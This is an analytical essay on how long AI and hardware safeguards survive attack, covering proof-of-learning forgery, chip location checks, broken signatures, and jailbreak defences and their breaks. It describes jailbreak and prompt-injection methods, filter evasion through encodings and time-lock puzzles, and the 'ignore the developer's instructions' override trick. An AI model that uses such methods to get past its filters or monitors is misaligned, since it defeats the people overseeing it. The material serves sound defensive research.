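A forger who has stolen a finished model needs to invent a plausible training history for it. In work posted in August 2021 and presented in 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to do this with less computation than training takes. They made small changes to the training data so that when a verifier repeated each step, the result would land within the allowed error, δ, of an invented checkpoint. The claim that forgery would take at least as much computation as training had lasted five months, about as long as the refuted claims about unlearning.

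In 2023 Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the original designers, found that the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or easy to block by changing the verifier's settings. They described new attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. They concluded that nobody can prove a scheme of this type secure without solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn.

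Later proposals tighten different parts of the check. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) have the trainer commit to the order of the data in advance. Their verifier tests whether the model at each checkpoint performs slightly better on data it has just seen, as a model normally does. This caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh (2024) removed the need for a tolerance by recording how each number was rounded, so that an auditor with a different type of GPU could reproduce the training exactly. But the auditor has to repeat the training, which would be very expensive for a large model.

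A zero-knowledge proof would let the trainer convince a verifier without revealing the data or repeating the run. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024, but it took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters and are trained over many thousands of steps.

All these methods check a run that the trainer has declared. A treaty would also need evidence that there were no undeclared runs. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they hold, so that inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a run on 1,000 chips out of 100,000, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. This works only if the records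 are honest and the inspectors have a complete list of chips, and smuggled chips would be missing from that list.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to find those missing chips. Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. CSET judged that only physical inspections and one type of geolocation, ping-based verification, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

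Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the pings work. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must come from within 150 × t kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. Each millisecond the chip spends computing its reply loosens the limit by 150 kilometres. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

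An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but can make it look nearer only if another device near the server answers with the chip's key. The check is therefore only as secure as that key. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports ping-based checks, expects them to run inside existing confidential-computing features and argues that a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That would be difficult if every GPU had its own well-protected key. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks as a remedy for stolen attestation keys, but location checks also depend on attestation keys, so physical inspection is needed.

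The technology moved towards wide use in late 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

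Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

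The Act may not lead to tracking on the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the March version would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead, and would give the department up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

Other proposals would let a chip enforce rules as well as report on itself. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working at full capacity unless it receives a new signed licence. They also described chips that connect at high speed only to a fixed group of others, which would make large clusters harder to assemble. A chip's owner would have a strong reason to attack either mechanism, and licensing would depend on signatures, as attestation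 does.

### What a broken signature scheme would do

All the enclave attacks above extracted keys from hardware or read protected data, and none broke the signature scheme. Breaking the scheme would be worse, because the attacker wouldn't need access to any hardware.

Intel's SGX and TDX reports and the certificates above them, including Intel's root, use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, on the curve P-256. P-256 was reported in December 2026 to be weaker than expected. AMD's chips sign with the larger curve P-384, and the certificates above them use RSA. NVIDIA (2025) lists P-384 and the hash function SHA-384 for its network devices, and its GPUs also hold P-384 keys.

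Root certificates are public, so anyone who found a practical way to compute a P-256 private key from its public key could recover Intel's root key and certify processors that don't exist. Revoking individual chips would not help, since the attacker could invent more. Accepting only chips on a fixed list would also fail, because the attacker could compute those chips' private keys. On machines with Intel CPUs, the attacker could also use a forged CPU report to carry out the attack that TEE.fail used against Nvidia, even if Nvidia's own curve were still secure.

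The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, recommends that operators consider issuing their own certificates for their chips, partly to protect against a compromise of the manufacturer's keys. These certificates help if someone steals the manufacturer's root key, but not if the chip's signing algorithm is broken, because the chip still signs with the same fused key.

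Nobody can change that key, or the permanent boot code that checks firmware signatures, after the chip leaves the factory. New firmware could add a post-quantum attestation key, but the old fused key would have to authenticate it. The maker would therefore need to enrol the new key before the old scheme failed, in a way the owner couldn't fake. Nobody could remotely verify the identity of a chip that missed this step, so it would need physical inspection or replacement.

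As with any broken signature scheme, inspectors would also have to distrust reports signed earlier, unless somebody had stored or time-stamped the originals while the scheme was still secure.

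## Jailbreak defences under repeated attack

A jailbreak defence may break and recover many times, whereas a cipher usually breaks once. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the defences around it at any time, while a signing key burned into a chip is fixed once the chip leaves the factory. Attackers can also try again at any time, often for a fraction of a cent per attempt.

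### What each layer of defence sees

Refusal training fine-tunes the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model can use its full understanding of a conversation to decide when to refuse, but it must still answer similar questions from chemistry students and security engineers.

An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the user's prompt and can block it before the main model replies, so it can't take the reply into account. An output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. If it checks the reply without the prompt, it can miss harmful content whose meaning depends on the prompt. A system can also send a blocked request to another model rather than refuse it. According to Anthropic, when the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model answers instead.

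Account monitoring covers many conversations, so it can identify a user who repeatedly sets off the classifiers. The developer can then investigate or close the account. Monitoring is of little use against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few questions answered.

An open-weight model keeps only its refusal training, which further training can undo, as it does unlearning.

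### The record of defences against adversarial images

Researchers had been through this kind of contest before, with programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that people don't notice, but that the program now labels wrongly. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

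where f is the classifier and ε limits the size of the change. The usual attack computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the classifier's error. It nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeats.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting pictures designed to fool an image classifier, and defeated all ten. They searched for pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector, while many of the original tests had used pictures designed to fool only the classifier.

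The next year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what the three called obfuscated gradients. These defences added a step, such as rounding or random noise, that made the gradient useless. The standard attack then failed to find adversarial pictures that still existed, and the designers mistook this failure for security. Athalye and colleagues replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

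By 2020 most designers knew they should test their defences against adaptive attacks. Florian Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences that had been tested this way and broke all of them. The designers had often made only minor changes to existing attacks, or had targeted a part of the defence that didn't matter. Tramèr's team chose the thirteen for their teaching value, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field.

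One approach, adversarial training, did hold up. During training, the developer searches for the most damaging change to each picture and teaches the classifier to withstand it. This gives real protection, but only against the kinds of change the developer searched for.

### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language-model researchers forgot these lessons. Many tested new defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, which a defence can learn to block without getting any better at resisting new ones. Others ran generic attack programs with little computing power.

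The team attacked twelve published defences, choosing a method to suit each one. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page to hijack a model working for someone else.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to guide the next round. The team ran automated versions of this loop and also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

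| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% and 95% |

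Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, for example, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed set of attacks to 96% when the attacks were adapted to the defence.

An automated search that knew nothing about MELON's design succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the design, MELON should be judged only by the 95% figure.

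A simple program usually beats any human attacker on images, but people were still ahead on language models in 2025. In the subset of cases used to compare them, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while in every case at least one human contestant did.

These results provide little evidence about the resources an attack requires. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, to test whether each defence could be broken at all. Against the filters, the automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which most commercial systems don't reveal. Three of the four filters were small models of an older type. A developer could reasonably hope for better results from a stronger filter that reveals only whether it blocked a request.

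### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built filters of that stronger kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example requests and answers for each category, and software translates and paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. These examples are used to train an input classifier and an output classifier. At every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can cut the answer off early. The developer can cover a new subject or type of attack by editing the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without changing the main model.

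In the first test, 183 people tried for two months to find a universal jailbreak, which had to extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward was up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). One entry appeared to succeed because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

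That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the set of attacks was fixed, and tests of that kind had misled designers before.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a tougher test, in which the company opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days no one got the model to answer all eight questions, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage that real attackers lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers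 unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have updated them or investigated suspicious users.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then looked for weaknesses in these classifiers. Some attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Others disguised the answer so that it meant nothing without the question. Such disguises make the model less useful to the attacker, because it has to handle them as well as the problem. On a test of difficult science questions, two attacks of this kind cut the model's accuracy from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

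The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It took more compute to run, so the team put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

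| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

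The fall in cost is large and certain, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on so few vulnerabilities found. If the last system were no more robust than the first, we would expect testers to find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The probe helps partly because it makes different mistakes from the classifier behind it. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if the same attacks fool both.

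Testers found no universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the two-stage system's reward programme found none either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in a reward programme is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers can do. Sharma and colleagues also withheld some details of their system for security reasons, so public testers knew less about it than Kerckhoffs's principle assumes attackers know.

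### Expert hours, queries and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, but needed more than 7 hours and a new technique to break the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily.

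This roughly 40-fold rise is progress, especially against amateurs, who would need far longer than AISI's experts. In cryptographic terms, however, it adds only about 5 bits of security. It also comes from just two systems and one subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model took 5 hours to break on biological questions but 10 minutes on other harmful ones. AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so defences don't improve automatically as models do, and someone has to fund the work. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

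Expert hours are also a poor measure once software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack whose only feedback is whether the system blocked each attempt. The attack produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers with 660,000 queries costing about $330, and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000 queries costing about $210. With some extra prompting, the answers from Anthropic's model contained an average of 68% of the technical details that graders were looking for.

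The $330 doesn't include the months of research that AISI spent on the method. An expert at one leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. But most of this work has to be done only once, whereas human red-teamers have to start afresh on each new defence.

The attack's weak point is the number of queries it needs. AISI used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the developer closed each account after 100 blocks, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop such attacks and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

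The broadest comparison from 2026 gives its results in dollars. In July the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with attacks it assembled from 67 known techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) calls an attack universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
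|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and is a statistical minimum for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit. It isn't a minimum for every attacker, because the study left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, such as AISI's automated attack. Nobody has published what that attack costs against these newer models.

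The announcement also overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every subject. Timm and colleagues required it to work in only one. They found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, where expert guidance had led to ten for its predecessor. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 did the same as the older model or worse.

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the cost of an attack depends on the most weakly defended model that is capable enough for the task. In July 2026, that cost was tens of dollars for a determined amateur, even though the best defences had improved a great deal.

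### The argument that a weaker filter must miss something

A group that includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has proved a limit on what filters can do. The proof of Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open but only after a set amount of computing. In the classic version, the solver must square a number t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

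x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2^t) (mod N)

No known shortcut exists for someone who doesn't know the prime factors of N. The person who made the puzzle knows them and can get to the end quickly, so the puzzle takes much less time to make than to open.

The theorem has four premises:

1. The model can produce harmful output, and the filter's designer can query the model but not look inside it.
2. Ordinary prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
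3. The filter runs much faster than the model, and it has to let ordinary prompts through.
4. Secure time-lock puzzles exist.

Under these premises, for some models, someone can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from ordinary ones. The prompt hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. Premise 3 is realistic because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the computation needed for every answer, and would itself need to be trustworthy.

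The theorem is that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes a stronger claim in its title. But the gap between filter and model also exists in practice. In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues got past the filters of several commercial models with a far simpler disguise that only the models could decode. AISI likewise warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that its monitor doesn't.

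Letting the filter rewrite prompts before passing them on doesn't solve the problem. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful message can survive a filter that makes the same edits. Progress on durable watermarks would therefore weaken this kind of filter.

They also prove a result about output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers. It is less worrying for weapon instructions, which an expert can usually recognise.

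A developer's best response is to give up the first premise and give the filter access to the model's activations. Once the model has decoded a hidden request, its activations may reveal it, and a probe can read them without repeating the decoding. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Refusal training has the same advantage, because the same model decodes the request and either answers or refuses it. The proof that filters fail doesn't cover either method, but neither has been proven to work.

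### Time to break and time to repair

Developers can often repair a filter without retraining the main model, so a new version could in principle be running within hours. Published repair times are scarce, and the best-documented case took much longer. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5, and the company had to switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to have learned of a jailbreak, although thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws.

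Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later, with a new classifier. The 19 days include the time the government took to decide, so the engineering may have been much quicker. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. At a 1% failure rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the repair also depends on limiting repeated attempts.

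Repairs can also inconvenience honest users. Anthropic says the classifiers on the later Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still block some harmless work to leave a margin of safety. The company had found no jailbreak of critical severity for that model.

Since defences break repeatedly, a useful measure is the share of time for which a working jailbreak exists. Let B be the average time from a repair to the next break, D the time the developer takes to notice the break, and R the time it takes to repair it. The share is then

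(D + R) / (B + D + R)

If a new universal jailbreak appears 30 days after each repair, the results look like this:

| Time to notice | Time to repair | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 hours | 4% |
| 1 day | 19 days | 40% |
| 60 days | 6 hours | 67% |

The second row assumes that the model stays online during the repair. Switching it off, as Anthropic did, ends the exposure but leaves every user without the model.

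The third row is the hardest to rule out. People who post jailbreaks online or claim rewards for them alert the developer quickly, but someone planning a serious crime would keep quiet. The developer then depends on monitoring to notice the break, and fast repair achieves little. Patching a single jailbreak also doesn't stop an automated search that can produce another. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to AISI's attack with measures against the method itself.

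The share of time a model is exposed is a sensible measure for misuse that needs continuing access, such as a long hacking campaign. It is less useful when an attacker needs only one set of answers, because a single period of exposure may be long enough to get them and the developer can't take them back.

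## Turning the record into a forecast

Five claims about unlearning lasted four to five months before being refuted, while the ten broken schemes in the GAUGE chronology lasted 12.5 years on average. Which figure better predicts how long the next AI safeguard will last depends on how much that safeguard resembles a cipher.

### Where the comparison with cryptography holds

| Feature | Established cipher or signature | Watermark | Unlearning | Compute attestation | Jailbreak defence |
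|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact definition of a successful attack | Yes | For forgery; removal depends on a judgement of quality | In theory; tests use exam scores | Yes: a false report passes | No: graders decide how much help is too much |
| Security margin | Often 40 bits or more | None for most | None | Large for the signature, none for keys in Intel's enclaves | None |
| Reduction to a studied problem | Some public-key schemes | Pseudorandom codes only | No | Signature only, and partly | No |
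| Years of public attack | Up to 50 | About 4 | About 3 | About 10 | About 4 |
| Ease of repair | Slow | New output only | Easy on a server, impossible after release | Updates for firmware, none for fused keys | Hours to weeks |
| Attacker's access | Everything but the key | The text, sometimes a detector | Prompts, or all the weights | The chip itself | Prompts |

Cryptographers usually define a successful attack as a win in a game with fixed rules, which an attacker with limited computing power either wins or loses. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) defines such a game for image classifiers. Nobody has an equally precise rule for jailbreaks, and Anthropic called one of the four winning entries in its public test "borderline". Two laboratories can therefore disagree about whether an attack has broken a defence.

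A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some well-known hard problem. The problem's track record then counts as evidence for the new scheme's security. Cryptography has fewer reductions than outsiders tend to assume. AES has none, and nobody has proved that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. But jailbreak defences and unlearning have no well-known hard problem to reduce to, so every new design starts with no track record.

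The most important difference from ciphers is that most AI safeguards have no safety margin, because attacks on them are already affordable. An attacker can retrain a filtered model for about $140, search for a universal jailbreak for $330 or build a memory interposer for under $1,000. The open question is therefore when somebody competent will try, rather than when an attack will become affordable.

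The record of broken cryptography applies directly to the signatures inside compute attestation, because cryptography uses the same signatures. It also applies well to pseudorandom watermarks, which come with security claims in bits. For ordinary watermarks, it helps forecast forgery but not removal, because removal doesn't involve the key. Unlearning resembles cryptography in that an attacker can keep a published model, as they can an intercepted message. Jailbreak defences share with cryptography only the rule that a fair test assumes the attacker knows the design.

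### Software security and copy protection as rivals

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary software security is the better precedent for safety training. Professional code contains about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, and an attacker may need only one. Defenders fix the hole an attacker used and leave similar ones open. Attacks are also much easier to invent than defences, so defenders fall behind however hard they work.

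Their closest parallel is memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites the part of memory that controls the program. It accounts for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of patches for languages such as C failed to end it, and the lasting fix was to use languages that make the error impossible. Language models have a worse form of the same weakness, because the developer's instructions and the user's text arrive in a single stream. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's models by telling the model to ignore them. The trick was widely known, so nearly all of those 22 months was repair time.

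This is a convincing account of jailbreaks, but it doesn't give us an estimate of how long a safeguard will last. Nobody records the date a web browser "broke", because people find and fix new browser flaws every month. The useful statistic from software is how many new flaws people find for a given amount of searching.

Copy protection does have a dated record of failure, and it is a useful comparison for any safeguard whose attacker owns the equipment. The Content Scramble System (CSS) encrypts films on DVDs. The first players went on sale in Japan in November 1996, and every customer who bought one had the secret keys stored inside it. In October 1999 programmers who had extracted a key from a software player released DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Within weeks Frank Stevenson showed that they hadn't needed that key, because the 40-bit cipher was so weak that a home computer could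 recover a disc's key in under a minute.

HDCP protects video on the cable between a player and a screen. Intel released the first version in 2000. In 2001 Scott Crosby and four colleagues showed that anyone who collected the keys of about 40 devices could calculate the master secret behind all of them. Somebody posted the master secret online in September 2010, when millions of televisions already relied on it, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine.

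CSS lasted three years, about as long as Intel's SGX lasted before Foreshadow. HDCP lasted ten years, with nine years of warning. Two cases can't give a reliable rate, and CSS is a harsh comparison for attestation because its designers kept a poor cipher secret, whereas attestation uses published ciphers. Copy protection is still the better precedent for attestation under a hostile owner and for open-weight models, because the cipher mattered less than the attacker's ability to take the device apart in private. Software security is the better precedent for hosted models. The method of counting carries over from cryptography in every case, but the rates should come from the safeguards themselves where possible.

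### How well cryptographers have forecast

In August 1977 the inventors of RSA published an encrypted message in *Scientific American* and offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. This required finding the two prime factors of a 129-digit number, later called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years on a machine that did a billion modular multiplications a second. A team with about 600 volunteers and more than 1,600 computers factored RSA-129 in April 1994. The main computation took less than 220 days.

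*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, the team's own account by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, examines why the estimate was wrong. Rivest may have miscounted the zeros, which would explain a factor of ten. Nearly all the rest of the error came from better mathematics. A method that nobody had invented in 1977 would probably find the factors in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine, 240 quadrillion times faster than the estimate.

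Short-range forecasts were much more accurate. Researchers used a 116-digit factorisation to predict that factoring a 120-digit number would take 950 "mips years", a rough unit of computing work, and it took 825. Scaling up from 120 digits gave an estimate of 4,200 for RSA-129, and the true figure was between 4,000 and 6,000. The same method then gave an estimate of at least 500,000 for a 512-bit key. Atkins and colleagues warned against trusting that number because a newer algorithm was on its way. When researchers used the new algorithm to factor a 512-bit key in August 1999, it took fewer than 10,000 mips years.

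The most careful long-range attempt is by Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, which came out in 2001. They took DES as adequate for business until 1982 and calculated how long a key would have to be to offer the same protection in any later year. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and that factoring methods would also become twice as good every 18 months. Together these remove 1.43 bits of security a year. Here is how their table compares with the public record:

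| Number factored | Bits | Last adequate year in their table | Year factored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 426 | 1982 | 1994 | 12 years |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 1986 | 1999 | 13 years |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 1994 | 2009 | 15 years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 1996 | 2020 | 24 years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 1998 | 2026 | 28 years |

They meant to give safe minimums and expected secret work to be years ahead of published work, so a gap is not an error in itself. But the gap should have stayed about the same, and it more than doubled. By the standard formula for the newer algorithm's running time, the difficulty of the hardest key publicly factored grew by about 18 bits between 1999 and 2026, or 0.66 bits a year, less than half the assumed pace. Lenstra later revised the forecast downwards. For 2026, the original table lists a 2,236-bit key, while the update gives 1,569 to 1,855 bits, according to *Cryptographic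 Key Length Recommendation*, a site that compares such advice.

Other experts made the same mistake less formally. Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that 1,024-bit keys were the next hurdle. An anonymous tracking site, *Is RSA broken?* (2026), still listed the 1,024-bit challenge number as unfactored on 1 December 2026. It estimates that factoring this number would take 30 times as much work as RSA-896, which took about 30 years of GPU time. At $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost around $32 million, so a government could probably have done it secretly. Estimates for longer keys are even rougher. The site rates a 2,048-bit key at about 112 bits of security, while *New RSA number factored* rates it at 107, a 32-fold difference in the estimated work to break it.

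For elliptic curves, the error may be in the other direction. Lenstra and Verheul gave two minimum key sizes for 2026, 170 bits if nobody improved the attacks and 205 bits if attacks improved as fast as those on RSA. They warned that a really new idea might be fatal, and that some researchers expected surprises from the rich structure of elliptic curves. If the December 2026 reports about 256-bit curves turn out to describe a practical break, both numbers were far too low. They also said that their table excluded any system they thought at risk of sudden collapse.

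Forecasts of quantum computers are harder to score because few have come due. The Global Risk Institute has surveyed experts since 2019, and only the earliest five-year forecasts have expired. Most respondents rightly gave a code-breaking machine almost no chance of arriving within five years. Gupta and Rana use these surveys to derive an 18% chance of such a machine by about 2043 and an 83% chance by 2068. The first figure looks low, because the institute's 2024 survey put the chance at roughly a fifth to a third by 2034. The experts also have to predict both how quickly the machines will improve and how large a machine an attack will need. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. By 2025 Gidney had reduced the estimate to under a million without relying on better hardware.

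So cryptographers have been good at estimating, a few years ahead, the resources a known attack will need, but bad at predicting new ideas, both missing some and expecting others that never came. Whether an AI safeguard with no safety margin fails usually depends on a new idea or the first serious attempt to break it, so it needs a statistical forecast instead of an engineering one.

### The hazard rate

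The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that something which has survived to age t fails in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. *SimHawNet* (2022) gives the standard result that the chance of surviving past t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

and if the hazard is a constant h, this becomes

S(t) = exp(−ht)

If the hazard h is constant, a scheme that has lasted 20 years is as likely to last another five as a new scheme is to last its first five. This assumption is often false, but it is a simple starting point. Under it, the best estimate of h is the number of breaks divided by the total time exposed. Each broken scheme contributes the time until its break, and each unbroken one contributes its current age.

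*Attributing Hacks* (2016) modeled a website's hazard rate for being hacked as the sum of the hazards from its features. The same method could in principle add up the hazards from a safeguard's published weaknesses. But ten breaks are too few to estimate several such effects, so the calculations below leave these effects out.

With so few breaks the uncertainty is large. If breaks arrive at random, the true expected number lies in these ranges with 95% confidence:

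| Breaks observed | Range for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

Dividing by the time exposed gives the range for h.

The ten broken cryptographic schemes in the GAUGE chronology lasted a combined 125 years, and the twelve unbroken ones have lasted 313 so far. The hazard rate h is therefore 10/438, or 2.3% a year, with a range of 1.1% to 4.2%. The chance that a listed scheme breaks within five years is 1 − exp(−0.114) = 11%, with a range of 5% to 19%.

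The constant rate doesn't fit the data especially well. It gives a scheme a 61% chance of lasting 22 years, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate from the same data is 45%. All ten breaks happened by age 22, and the schemes that lasted longer have since gone a combined 106 years without one. The constant rate predicts 2.4 breaks over those years and only about a 9% chance of seeing none. The hazard therefore probably falls with age, but the evidence is thin.

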